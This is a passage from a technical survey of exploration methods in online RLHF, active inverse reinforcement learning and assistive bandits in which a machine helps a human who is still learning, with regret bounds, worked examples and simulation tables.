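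In offline RLHF, annotators compare a fixed set of answers, while in online RLHF they compare new answers from the model as it trains. The simplest online methods draw both answers from the current model and rely on its randomness to explore. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail even with only two possible answers. If the reference model almost never gives the better answer, the annotators may never see it. For any λ below about 0.087, there is a reference model with which the trained model has a fixed chance of falling short of the optimum by at least 1/8 in every one of the first ½exp(1/(8λ)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds when λ = 0.01.

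### Optimism in Exploratory Preference Optimization

Optimism means treating each option as if it were as good as it could plausibly be given the data, as the upper confidence bound method does. Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, applies this idea to language models with a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method that does not need a separate reward model.

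DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a model gives an answer more probability than the reference model does, that model is the best policy for some reward function in which the answer scores well. Every candidate model therefore implies a reward for each answer, λ ln(model probability / reference probability), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO picks the model whose implied rewards best account for the annotators' choices. XPO starts from the reference model and repeats these steps:

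1. For a new prompt, the machine draws one answer from the current model and one from the reference model.
2. The human picks the better answer, and the machine adds the comparison to its data.
3. For each candidate model, the machine adds up −ln σ(implied reward of the preferred answer − implied reward of the rejected one) over all comparisons so far. A low total means a good fit.
4. It adds α times the sum of ln(candidate's probability) over all the reference answers drawn so far.
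5. The candidate with the lowest total becomes the next model.

At the end, the machine keeps the best model from any round. If α is zero, step 4 disappears and the method is nearly the same as online DPO with passive exploration.

Step 4 favours models that give familiar reference answers little probability. Such a model must give other answers more probability, which amounts to predicting that some of them are much better. The model keeps showing those answers as long as the comparisons do not contradict the prediction. If the answers are good, the machine gains reward. If they are poor, the human rejects them, and the rejections count against the model in step 3.

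If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the best policy is among the candidates, XPO's shortfall after T rounds is of order e^(2R)√(C/T), ignoring logarithms and smaller factors, where R is the range of the rewards. C measures how hard it is to cover all the answers that the candidates might give. With two possible answers, it is at most 2, however bad the reference model is. The shortfall no longer depends exponentially on 1/λ, but the factor e^(2R) multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy by e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for R = 10.

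### Choices that are almost certain

The factor e^(2R) arises because large reward differences are hard to measure from comparisons. If one answer's reward is 10 higher than another's, the Bradley–Terry human prefers the worse one only once in about 22,000 comparisons, and if the difference is 8, once in about 3,000. After the better answer wins 500 times in a row, the machine can identify it but can hardly distinguish a difference of 8 from one of 10 or 20. An error of 0.00001 in the estimated win rate changes the estimated reward difference by about 0.2 when the true difference is near 10, but by only 0.00004 when it is near zero.

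It is hard for the machine to choose between two good answers when it has only compared each of them with a bad one. Li and Yan use an example with three answers, with rewards of, say, 10, 8 and 0. The reference model nearly always gives the answer worth 0. Because XPO takes one answer in each pair from the reference model, it keeps comparing the good answers with the bad one, and both win almost every time. Telling them apart this way takes thousands of comparisons. If the machine compared the good answers with each other, the better one would win 88% of the time, and a couple of dozen comparisons would be enough.

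Li and Yan prove that this sampling scheme can leave the model short of the optimum in every round from the second to about the 11,000th if the reference model gives each good answer less than once in 11,000 times. The guaranteed shortfall is small, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64. The duration is the important part because it grows exponentially with the reward range.

Drawing both answers from an optimistic model is not a safe alternative, because the machine can get stuck comparing poor answers with each other. Li and Yan give an example using an earlier algorithm, value-incentivized preference optimization. One answer is worth 1, two are worth 0, and the machine measures its optimism relative to a baseline that consists mostly of the best answer. With probability 4/9, the best answer does not come up in the first round. The machine then has no evidence about the baseline,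 so its most optimistic estimate is that the poor answers beat it by as much as possible. It keeps comparing the two poor answers, from which it can't learn how either compares with the best one. With a maximum reward of 1 and λ = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the machine loses at least half a unit of reward in every round from the second to about the 11,000th.

### Better opponents

Xie and colleagues regarded the exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed it by comparing the model's answers with those of an opponent and replacing that opponent as the model improves. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about R stages. The first opponent is the reference model, and the model trained in each stage becomes the opponent for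 the next. Within a stage the opponent is fixed, and the exploration bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against it instead of a high predicted reward.

Against a bad opponent, the machine cannot distinguish an excellent answer from a fairly good one, but it can find an answer that wins most of the time. Such an answer must be better than the opponent by at least a constant amount, so the opponent improves with each stage. After about R stages, the opponent is close to the best answers and the remaining differences are clear in the win rates. Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate.

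The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best reward is then of order dR⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that determine the win rates. For R = 10, the factor R⁷ is ten million, while XPO's factor e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The result again assumes that the human's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The main theorem also assumes that win rates are linear in the features, though the paper extends it to more general cases.

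In practice the gains were modest. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of the human. On new prompts of the same kind, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, XPO 73.0% and DPO with passive exploration 72.4%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, the scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order. SE-POPO and XPO also produced slightly longer answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the form of the two methods' bonuses.

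Some later work avoids the exponential factor by defining regret differently. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses preference regret, which measures performance by win rates instead of rewards. This is reasonable if the goal is to win comparisons, but answers with very different rewards can have nearly the same win rate. Against an answer with reward 0, the win rates of answers with rewards 8 and 10 differ by only 0.0003.

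Li and Yan's own algorithm changes the opponent in every round, comparing an answer from the current model with one from the previous round's model. It measures optimism relative to the current model. The regret grows as T^((λ+1)/(λ+2)), where λ is the strength of the penalty (β in their notation), and depends only polynomially on the number of answers and the reward range. With no penalty, this is the usual √T. The exponent rises to about 0.505 at λ = 0.02 and 2/3 at λ = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors requires some slowdown of this kind.

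Their theorem covers a fixed set of answers to a single prompt. It assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a reference model that roughly matches the human's preferences. Where the human strongly prefers one answer to another, the reference model may make the worse answer at most κ times as likely as the better one. The regret bound contains the factor κ^λ, so a mismatch raises the bound only slightly when the penalty is weak. With κ = 11,000 and λ = 0.02, this factor is only 1.2.

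Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compare each new policy with the previous one, but explore with a method like Thompson sampling. The machine draws a reward function at random from those that fit the data and finds the best policy for it. In problems with many steps, this is easier to compute than optimism. For Bradley–Terry choices and rewards linear in d features, the regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms. Here κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. If the differences go up to 10, κ is about 22,000 and the factor √κ in the bound is about 150, so the bound still grows exponentially with the reward range.

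These guarantees rely on choices that follow a single formula exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows comparisons from several sources that deviate from the formula, and proves upper and lower regret bounds that depend on a limit on their total deviation.

### When the penalty does the exploring

All of these exploration methods may be unnecessary when the penalty is strong. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a machine that adds no exploration bonus. It fits a model to the annotators' choices, computes the best penalised policy for that model and compares the policy's answers with the reference model's. Its regret grows only as ln T.

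The penalty keeps this machine from abandoning a good option, which the greedy bandit rule can do. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy gives each answer at least e^(−1/λ) times its reference probability, or about 37% of it when λ = 1. The machine therefore keeps collecting evidence about every answer that the reference model gives reasonably often.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. In an ordinary bandit, a small error in an estimated reward can make the machine switch arms and lose the whole gap in reward between them. With the penalty, the best policy is a mixture of answers, and a small error only shifts the proportions. Near the optimum, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as ln T.

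However, regret grows only logarithmically partly because it is measured against the best penalised policy, which still gives poor answers. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 0.2, the reference model gives them equally often and λ = 1. The best penalised policy picks the better answer only 55% of the time. Compared with always giving the better answer, it loses 0.09 per round, or about 900 over 10,000 rounds, and none of this counts as regret. The penalty works like epsilon-greedy with a fixed epsilon, where regret is measured against a benchmark that explores just as much.

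The guarantee is useless when the penalty is weak (small λ), because Wu and colleagues' bound contains a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ at λ = 0.02. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' proof that passive exploration fails when λ is small. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used λ = 1 and six possible answers, greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism.

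Their assumptions about the human are unusually weak. One version of the theorem requires only that each pair of answers has a fixed win rate, so preferences may be circular. It measures a policy by its performance against its strongest opponent. A second version assumes Bradley–Terry choices. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also allows preferences that do not come from a single reward, but its regret bounds require options with diverse enough features, which the paper says may be restrictive for RLHF.

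*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) extends the logarithmic bound to many other penalties. An f-divergence takes the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability, applies a convex function f and averages the result over the reference model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the case f(x) = x ln x. The theorem excludes penalties such as total variation, under which the best policy could give some answers zero probability. It assumes Bradley–Terry choices and rewards between 0 and 1.

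The paper presents two exploration methods. The first adds an optimistic bonus and has regret of order ln T. The second mainly shows answers whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimates changed slightly, and its final policy falls short by an amount of order 1/T in the limit. The second method did better in simulations with ten possible answers, but greedy sampling was again competitive.

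Greedy sampling can even have finite total regret if regret is measured only on the answer that the fitted rewards rank highest. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures regret this way and ignores the answers that the machine shows to collect feedback. The machine can then explore without adding to its regret, and the total stops growing once the machine has identified the best answer. In a simulation with six answers, this happened after about 100 comparisons.

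Kang assumes Bradley–Terry choices, or the Boltzmann formula when the human chooses from more than two answers. The best answer must also lead the runner-up by some minimum margin under every reward function the machine considers, and the reference model must be able to give it. Under the same conditions, comparisons of the reference model's own answers are enough, without online training. The chance of picking the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, but the rate can be very slow if the reference model seldom gives the best answer.

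### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A machine can also ask the human to show it what to do. A demonstration may contain actions that the machine would never have proposed. The machine still has to decide which situations to ask about, because demonstrations take up people's time and natural data may contain few examples of dangerous situations.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the machine chooses a starting state, and the human then acts from there for a while, for example by driving in a simulator. The machine is given a description of how the environment works but not the reward, and it keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The goal is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

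Earlier methods chose their questions by less direct measures. One requested demonstrations in states where the human's actions were hardest to predict. But if two routes are equally good, a Boltzmann-rational human takes each one half the time, and the choice stays unpredictable however much the machine learns. The method can therefore keep asking about the same uninformative state forever. Another requested demonstrations from the starting states where its own policy risked the most regret, but the mistake might come much later along the route, where a demonstration would be more informative.

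Bajgar and colleagues' method, PAC-EIG, looks for the mistakes themselves. The immediate regret in a state is the value lost by taking the machine's chosen action there and acting optimally afterwards. The machine chooses a question as follows:

1. It draws many reward functions from its current distribution and works out the value of every action under each.
2. For each state and action, it records whether its own choice is at least as good as that action, worse by at most ε(1 − γ), or worse by more than that. Here γ is the discount factor, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.
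3. For each possible starting state, it simulates the demonstrations that a human with these rewards would give.
4. It asks for a demonstration from the state where the simulated demonstrations reveal most, on average, about the labels from step 2.

The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because a loss that large at every step adds up, with discounting, to ε over an unlimited future. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the machine can lose up to 0.1 per step. Since the labels concern only the quality of its choices, the machine does not ask about details that would not change them. For example, once it has learned that lava is bad enough to walk around, it does not need to learn exactly how bad.

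Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed to reach the target. Earlier guarantees assumed a perfectly rational human, for whom one observation of each state is enough to determine the best policy. Bajgar and colleagues instead assume a Boltzmann-rational human, who sometimes makes mistakes, so the machine may have to ask about the same state several times. The machine also needs the human's rationality parameter, β. If it overestimates β, it will treat mistakes as preferences and may stop asking too soon.

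## When the human is still learning, the machine must explore on the human's behalf

A comparison or a demonstration is only useful if the human knows how good the options are, and people often have to try things to find out. Chan and colleagues describe a robot that helps organise a desk for someone who is still experimenting with layouts. The person's requests show what has worked so far, but the best layout may be one they would never have tried. A robot that sets up unfamiliar layouts can help them discover it, though some of those layouts will be worse.

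### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues turn this situation into a bandit problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and the rewards they brought.
2. The machine pulls an arm, which may or may not be the suggested one. It knows all the past suggestions and pulls, but none of the rewards.
3. The human sees which arm the machine pulled and what reward it paid.

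As in an assistance game, the human and the machine both want a high total reward, but here the human, like the machine, starts without knowing each arm's average reward. Regret depends only on the arms that the machine pulls, so a suggestion that the machine ignores has no effect on regret.

The machine can always do as well as the human would alone, by pulling whichever arm the human suggests. It cannot do better than the best ordinary bandit algorithm, because it never has more information about the arms than an algorithm that made the same pulls and saw the rewards. The logarithmic lower bound on regret therefore applies again, and the finite regret that was possible with a human who already knew the best arm no longer is. How far the machine can improve on a human who learns badly remains an open question.

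### Exploring on a schedule

Proposition 2 of Chan and colleagues shows that the machine can make the team consistent if the human is noisily greedy. Such a human suggests the arm with the highest observed average reward more often than any other arm, with random slips. They learn from what they see but may not explore enough.

The machine fixes a set of rounds for each arm in advance and pulls that arm in those rounds, whatever the human suggests. Each set is infinite, but its rounds become so rare that their share of all rounds approaches zero. In the remaining rounds, the machine pulls the arm that the human has suggested most often so far.

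In the proof, the machine pulls every arm infinitely often, so the average reward that the human has seen from each arm approaches its true value. From some round on, the best arm therefore also looks best to the human, who suggests it more often than any other. Its total number of suggestions eventually exceeds every other arm's, and after that the machine loses reward only in the forced rounds, whose share of all rounds shrinks to zero.

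The schedule comes from early bandit theory. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considered a statistician who samples from two populations and wants the largest possible total. The statistician reserves increasingly rare rounds for sampling each population, and in all other rounds samples the one with the higher average so far. Chan and colleagues' machine instead relies on the human to compare the averages.

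### How many forced rounds are enough

Forcing an arm at every perfect square (rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on) gives 100 forced rounds in the first 10,000, while forcing one at every power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) gives 14. Both schedules satisfy Proposition 2, but they perform very differently.

To compare them, suppose the arms pay 60% and 40% of the time, as in the running example, and the machine alternates between the arms in the forced rounds. In the other rounds, it pulls the arm the human currently suggests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the human judges the arms by the forced rounds alone and always suggests the one with the higher average, tossing a coin if they are equal. After m forced pulls of each arm, the probability that the human prefers the worse one equals the probability of getting more tails than heads in 2m − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60%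 of the time.

| Over 10,000 rounds | Perfect squares | Powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced pulls of each arm | 50 | 7 |
| Regret from the forced rounds | 10 | 1.4 |
| Chance that the human prefers the worse arm at the end | 2% | 23% |
| Expected regret from following wrong suggestions | about 126 | about 478 |
| Total expected regret | about 136 | about 480 |

The sparse schedule reduces the regret from exploration by less than 9 but adds about 350 because the human stays misinformed. The difference grows with time. After ten million rounds, exploring at the powers of two has produced only 12 pulls of each arm, and the human still prefers the worse arm with a probability of 16%. The expected regret is then about 340,000, compared with about 500 for the perfect squares. Under the powers of two, the total number of rounds must quadruple for each arm to be pulled once more, and that lowers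 the chance of error by only 4–7%. The average regret per round still falls to zero, as stated in the proposition, but extremely slowly.

A human who also counts the unforced rounds will do better, since they soon learn how good the machine's usual arm is. But if that is the worse arm, they still have only seven pulls of the better one for comparison, and those seven average below 0.4 about 10% of the time. With 50 pulls, the average falls below 0.4 well under 1% of the time.

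The machine in the proposition is also slower than the one in the table, because it counts every suggestion since the start. If the human favours the worse arm for 1,000 rounds and then favours the better one just as strongly, the counts take about another 1,000 rounds to even out, and until then the machine overrules a human who is already right.

Proposition 2 gives no rate. A useful one would require further assumptions, because the proposition covers schedules of any sparsity and humans who suggest their favourite arm only slightly more often than the others, so that the counts take very long to separate.

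For a machine that does see rewards, it is known how often to force exploration. In *Deterministic Sequencing of Exploration and Exploitation for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Vakili, Liu and Zhao (2011) point out that regret must grow at least as fast as the number of forced rounds, since a fixed share of them goes to poorer arms. They prove that a number of order ln T is enough if the multiple of ln T is large enough for the gap. With yes/no rewards and a gap of 0.2, their theorem requires more than 50 ln T pulls of each arm, or about 460 in the first 10,000 rounds. That figure is cautious, but forcing exploration at the powers of two gives only about 0.7 ln T pulls per arm. Like the shrinking epsilon of Auer and colleagues, this method needs a known lower limit on the gap. Without one, the machine can make the number of forced rounds grow slightly faster than ln T, which brings regret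 as close to logarithmic growth as desired.

Qi, Guo and Zhu (2023), in *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems*, separate the two costs in a single formula. Their machine forces an arm whenever it has gone unpulled for too long, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. Let h(t) be the number of forced pulls of a poorer arm by round t. The expected total number of pulls of that arm in T rounds is at most

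h(T) + 2m e^(1/m) × Σ e^(−h(t)/m), summed over rounds 1 to T,

where m is 8σ²/gap² and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The term h(T) is the cost of exploring, and the sum is the cost of remaining errors. For yes/no rewards with a gap of 0.2, m is about 50. Seven forced pulls then reduce each term of the sum by only 13%, while 50 forced pulls reduce it by 63%.

If the allowed wait grows by one round each time, the number of wrong pulls is of order √T. If it grows by a constant factor, the number can be logarithmic, but only if the factor is small enough. In the example, the wait can grow by at most about 2% each time, whereas the powers of two double it. Qi and colleagues also make the factor depend on the number of rounds, which gives a bound of order (ln T)² in the long run, even if the gap is unknown.

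### Rates for particular kinds of learner

Two papers on recommender systems prove rates for a machine that sees only choices, by assuming more about how the human learns.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a user who accepts or rejects one recommended arm at a time. The user learns from the arms they accept and keeps a confidence interval for each arm. They reject an arm only if its whole interval lies below that of another arm, so they tend to accept unfamiliar arms. The machine's task is to identify the best arm with error probability at most δ.

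A rejection is strong evidence only if the user's intervals are reliable, and an inexperienced user's intervals often are not. For the standard type of user, the chance that a given interval misses the true average is at most about 2/n after n acceptances. With K arms, the machine must therefore wait for about 2K/δ acceptances before it can trust every rejection. For two arms and δ = 0.01, that is 400 acceptances.

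Yao and colleagues' machine starts with this preparation, recommending each arm in turn until the user rejects it. It then recommends whichever remaining arm has the fewest acceptances and permanently drops any arm the user rejects. The number of recommendations grows as 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. A machine that could observe the rewards would need only on the order of log(1/δ) recommendations. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles log(1/δ) but multiplies 1/δ by ten.

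In the simulations with 20 arms and δ = 0.01, the machine always found the best arm, after about 4,000 recommendations. A leading bandit method that treated acceptances as rewards stopped after about 3,200 and found the best arm 94.7% of the time, below the required 99%. It treated the user's early, poorly informed answers as reliable.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, consider items with d attributes, where neither the user nor the machine knows the attributes' weights. The machine offers two items, and the user picks one and learns from the reward. The user's estimate of an item is accurate only if they have consumed similar items. Biased recommendations can therefore bias what the user learns, and the user's choices then reinforce the bias.

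As in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the machine narrows down the possible weights by cutting an ellipsoid. Before each question, it calculates how inaccurate the user's answer might be. If the answer could be too inaccurate to cut the ellipsoid safely, the machine offers items of the kind the user knows least, solely to educate the user, and does not use the resulting choice. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops educating the user and recommends the item that looks best.

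Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is of order d²T^(1/2 + γ), where γ ranges from 0 for a user who learns efficiently to 1/2 for one who never converges on their true preferences. Over 10,000 rounds, the factor T^(1/2 + γ) is 100 when γ = 0 and 1,000 when γ = 1/4. When γ = 1/2, it is 10,000, the same as the number of rounds, so the bound is no longer useful. The result also requires a large and varied set of items, so that the machine can always find one from which the user can learn what they don't yet know.

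### Locking each other in

A machine that copies the human's most frequent suggestion, without any forced rounds, works when the human already knows the best arm. By Proposition 3 of Chan and colleagues, it is consistent under the mild condition that the human suggests the best arm most often. Proposition 4 shows that the same machine can fail when the human is a greedy learner. Chan calls this the main result in a 2026 retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*.

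The proof uses two arms, and the human already knows the average reward of one of them. Suppose the known arm's average reward is 0.4 and the unknown arm's true average is 0.6. The human suggests the unknown arm first, and it gives a reward of 0. Its observed average is now 0, so the human suggests the known arm, and each arm has one suggestion. Suppose the machine breaks the tie by staying with the arm it pulled last, and the unknown arm gives 0 again. The human suggests the known arm a second time, which gives it the most suggestions, and the machine pulls it.

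From then on, the unknown arm's average stays at 0 because the machine no longer pulls it. The human keeps suggesting the known arm because its average is higher, and the machine keeps following the suggestion. The team loses 0.2 in every later round. Because this sequence has a nonzero probability (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

But a greedy human would often get stuck even without the machine. Alone, they abandon the unknown arm as soon as its average drops below 0.4, which happens at the first pull with probability 0.4 and at some point with probability 0.55. Their expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 1,090, slightly more than if they picked at random. The team can get stuck only after the unknown arm's average has dropped below 0.4, when the human alone would already be stuck. In this example, the machine makes getting stuck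 less likely, because it is slow to follow the human's change of mind and so gives the unknown arm another chance. The problem is that the machine doesn't explore when the human won't.

Greedy learning fails far beyond such small examples. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who each read all earlier reviews, choose one of two products and leave a review. If each customer picks the product with the better average, the customers together behave like one greedy learner. The paper proves that they can get stuck on the worse product with substantial probability, even if they start with many reviews of both, so regret grows linearly. Moderate optimism about products with few reviews makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A small share of optimistic customers can protect everyone else because they keep reviewing the neglected product.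 A machine that occasionally forces a pull protects a greedy human in the same way.

People who explore for their own benefit may still explore too little to avoid the problem. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study users who each make several choices in a row, such as a few attempts to get an AI system to produce a good image. A user may try something new early on to choose better later, but each attempt has a small cost, and users explore only as much as benefits them within their own short series. For any fixed series length, the users as a group can still abandon the better of two options for good, and regret still grows linearly.

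The loss is more clearly the machine's fault when the human would have explored without help. In the two-arm example with both averages unknown, an epsilon-greedy human with an epsilon of 10%, working alone, would lose a little over 100 in 10,000 rounds. Now suppose the machine pulls only the arm the human suggests most often. In 16% of cases, the human has the bad start that traps the greedy rule, and then suggests the worse arm about 95% of the time. The machine treats the other 5% as slips and overrules them, so the human almost never gets to try the better arm again, and the team loses about 2,000. These cases alone bring the expected regret to about 300, roughly three times what the human would lose without help.

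The same can happen to a human whose exploration shrinks at a suitable rate and who would be consistent alone. A machine that models the human as noisily optimal cannot distinguish an experiment from a mistake. Ignoring rare suggestions removes only errors if the human really is noisily optimal, but it also deprives a learner of the evidence that could change their mind.

### A poor player who is easy to help

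A human who plays badly can still make an excellent teammate. Win-stay-lose-shift is a simple rule for arms that pay either 1 or 0. If the last pull paid 1, the human suggests the same arm again, and if it paid 0, they switch to another arm at random. The rule for two arms appears in Robbins's 1952 paper, with an exact formula for its long-run payoff. If the arms pay with probabilities a and b, the average payoff per round approaches

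(a + b − 2ab) / (2 − a − b).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, this is 0.52, so the human loses 0.08 per round compared with always choosing the better arm, or about 800 over 10,000 rounds. The loss per round never shrinks, because the human remembers only the last reward and abandons even the better arm whenever it pays 0. Robbins calculated that the rule loses at most about 0.172 per round, which happens when the arms pay with probabilities 0 and 0.586. Picking one arm at random and keeping it can lose up to 0.5 per round on average.

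In the assistive bandit, though, the machine can use each suggestion to work out the exact reward from the last pull. The reward was 1 if the human suggests the arm that the machine has just pulled, and 0 if they suggest any other arm. In the rounds below, the machine starts by trying arms A and B in turn.

| Round | Human suggests | Machine infers | Machine pulls | Reward, seen only by the human |
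|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing yet | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | A paid 1 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | B paid 0 | A | 0 |
| 4 | B | A paid 0 | B | 1 |
| 5 | B | B paid 1 | A | 1 |
| 6 | A | A paid 1 | | |

By round 6, the machine has identified A's rewards as 1, 0 and 1 and B's as 0 and 1. In round 3, the human suggests A only because B has just given a reward of 0. A machine that counted each suggestion as a vote would misread this one as further support for A.

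Since the machine learns each reward before its next pull, it can run any ordinary bandit algorithm. Proposition 5 states that the team can therefore match the optimal regret of an ordinary bandit with yes/no rewards. In the example, the lower bound for ordinary bandits gives an optimal regret of roughly 23 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 800 for the human alone.

The result depends on the machine knowing the human's rule and on the human following it without slips. The human's suggestions don't have to be sensible choices, because they can work as a code for the rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that a human who named one arm after every reward of 1 and another after every reward of 0 would be just as helpful.

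### How much the suggestions must reveal

Proposition 6 puts a lower limit on how much the human has to communicate. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that each of N arms is equally likely to be the best at the start, and that the machine pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f. The suggestions up to that round must then contain at least

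(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which arm is best.

With four arms, log₂ N is 2. To be wrong at most 10% of the time, the machine needs suggestions that contain at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. If the machine may be wrong half the time, the bound is zero. With two arms, as in the running example, the bound is never above zero, so it sets no minimum on the information needed.

The bound is loose because the proof simplifies Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information. The simplification counts the uncertainty about whether the machine is right as a full bit, but that uncertainty is only 0.47 bits if the machine errs 10% of the time. With four arms, the full inequality gives a minimum of about 1.37 bits for a 10% error rate and about 1.90 bits for a 1% error rate.

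The human's suggestions can't contain more information about the best arm than the human's own observations do, and those observations depend on which arms the machine pulls. Logarithmic regret requires the probability of a wrong pull to fall roughly as 1/t, so the machine needs nearly complete information about the best arm. If it only ever pulls its current best guess, the human never learns enough about the other arms to provide that information, however clearly they communicate.

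### Experiments with simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with an average drawn at random between 0 and 1. Three of the five simulated learners used, respectively, epsilon-greedy with an epsilon of 10%, win-stay-lose-shift and Thompson sampling. The fourth used the upper credible limit rule, a relative of UCB with random slips that other researchers had proposed as a model of how people play bandits. The fifth used the Gittins index, which is optimal when there is no final round and later rewards count for less.

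In one experiment, a machine watched the human make five choices and estimated the arms' averages without acting itself. It used either the correct model of the human or one that assumed the human was noisily optimal. The score was the logarithm of the probability density that the machine's estimate gave to the true averages. The score is zero before any observations, so a negative score means the machine would have scored higher by ignoring the human.

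In another experiment, the machine chose the pulls. Its policy was a recurrent neural network, which can carry information between rounds. In each round, the network received the last pull and the current suggestion. Chan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on simulated games to train a separate network for each type of human, including a noisily optimal one. The rewards were available during training but not testing. The last two columns of the table show how much the machine's help changed the human's total reward over 50 rounds.

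| Simulated human | Inference score, correct model | Inference score, noisily optimal model | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, noisily optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
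| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The correct model gave better estimates for every learner. With the noisily optimal model, three of the five scores were negative, so in those cases the machine's estimate was worse after five choices than at the start. When the human really was noisily optimal, the score was 1.55, well above that of any learner, so five choices are more informative when the human already knows what they want.

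With the correct model, the machine helped all the learners except the one that used the Gittins index, which was already close to optimal. The machine could have avoided this small loss by copying every suggestion, so its training was imperfect. With the noisily optimal model, the machine made four of the five learners worse off than they were without it. The epsilon-greedy learner lost the most, which fits the argument that such a machine mistakes experiments for errors. The exception was the learner that used the upper credible limit rule, probably because its choices are so noisy that the benefit of removing the noise outweighs the harm.

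Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from help. Its regret with the correct model was 3.5, about half its regret alone and close to the best unassisted learner's 3.2. According to Proposition 5, the last two figures could be equal, and Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to the approximate training.

They also measured how much the first five suggestions revealed about the best arm, for 12 policies that included more and less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. The more a policy revealed, the lower the team's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. The less random versions were easier to help. Many of the policies were variants of the same two rules, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be for 12 unrelated policies, but the trend also appeared within each family. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed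 Bandits*, reversed the roles, with 52 people choosing the arms and a machine making suggestions. They similarly found that how well the machine played alone did not reliably predict how well the team did.

In another variant, the machine starts each round by either pulling an arm itself or letting the human choose. It sees what the human would do only in rounds when it gives up control. The trained machine began by pulling the arms about equally often, so that the human could learn what each one was worth. It then let the human choose for a while and watched which arm they preferred. For the remaining rounds, it pulled that arm itself.

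The opening phase appeared only when Chan and colleagues trained the machine with a human who was still learning. A machine trained with a noisily optimal human gained nothing by showing that human the arms first. Win-stay-lose-shift was also less attractive in this variant, because whenever the machine let the human choose, the team had to pull the arm the human named. Switching away from a good arm after one bad result therefore reduced the team's reward.

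## What a human's own exploration reveals about the size of their preferences

In the assistive bandit, the human's experiments caused trouble because the machine easily mistook them for errors, but a machine that only watches can learn from them. A learner takes longer to give up on an option that is nearly as good as the best, so the time at which the human stops choosing an option shows roughly how much worse it is than the best.

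The size of a preference matters whenever the favourite is unavailable or costs more than the alternatives. A machine that has only the ranking cannot calculate whether the favourite is worth the extra cost.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives another reason to watch people learn. A driver practising on a new circuit gets into situations, some dangerous, that an expert would never enter, so an observer learns which ones to avoid. The method assumes that the learner improves by small steps in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For bandits, Guo and colleagues worked out how much a machine can learn from a single record of someone's choices.

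### The inverse bandit

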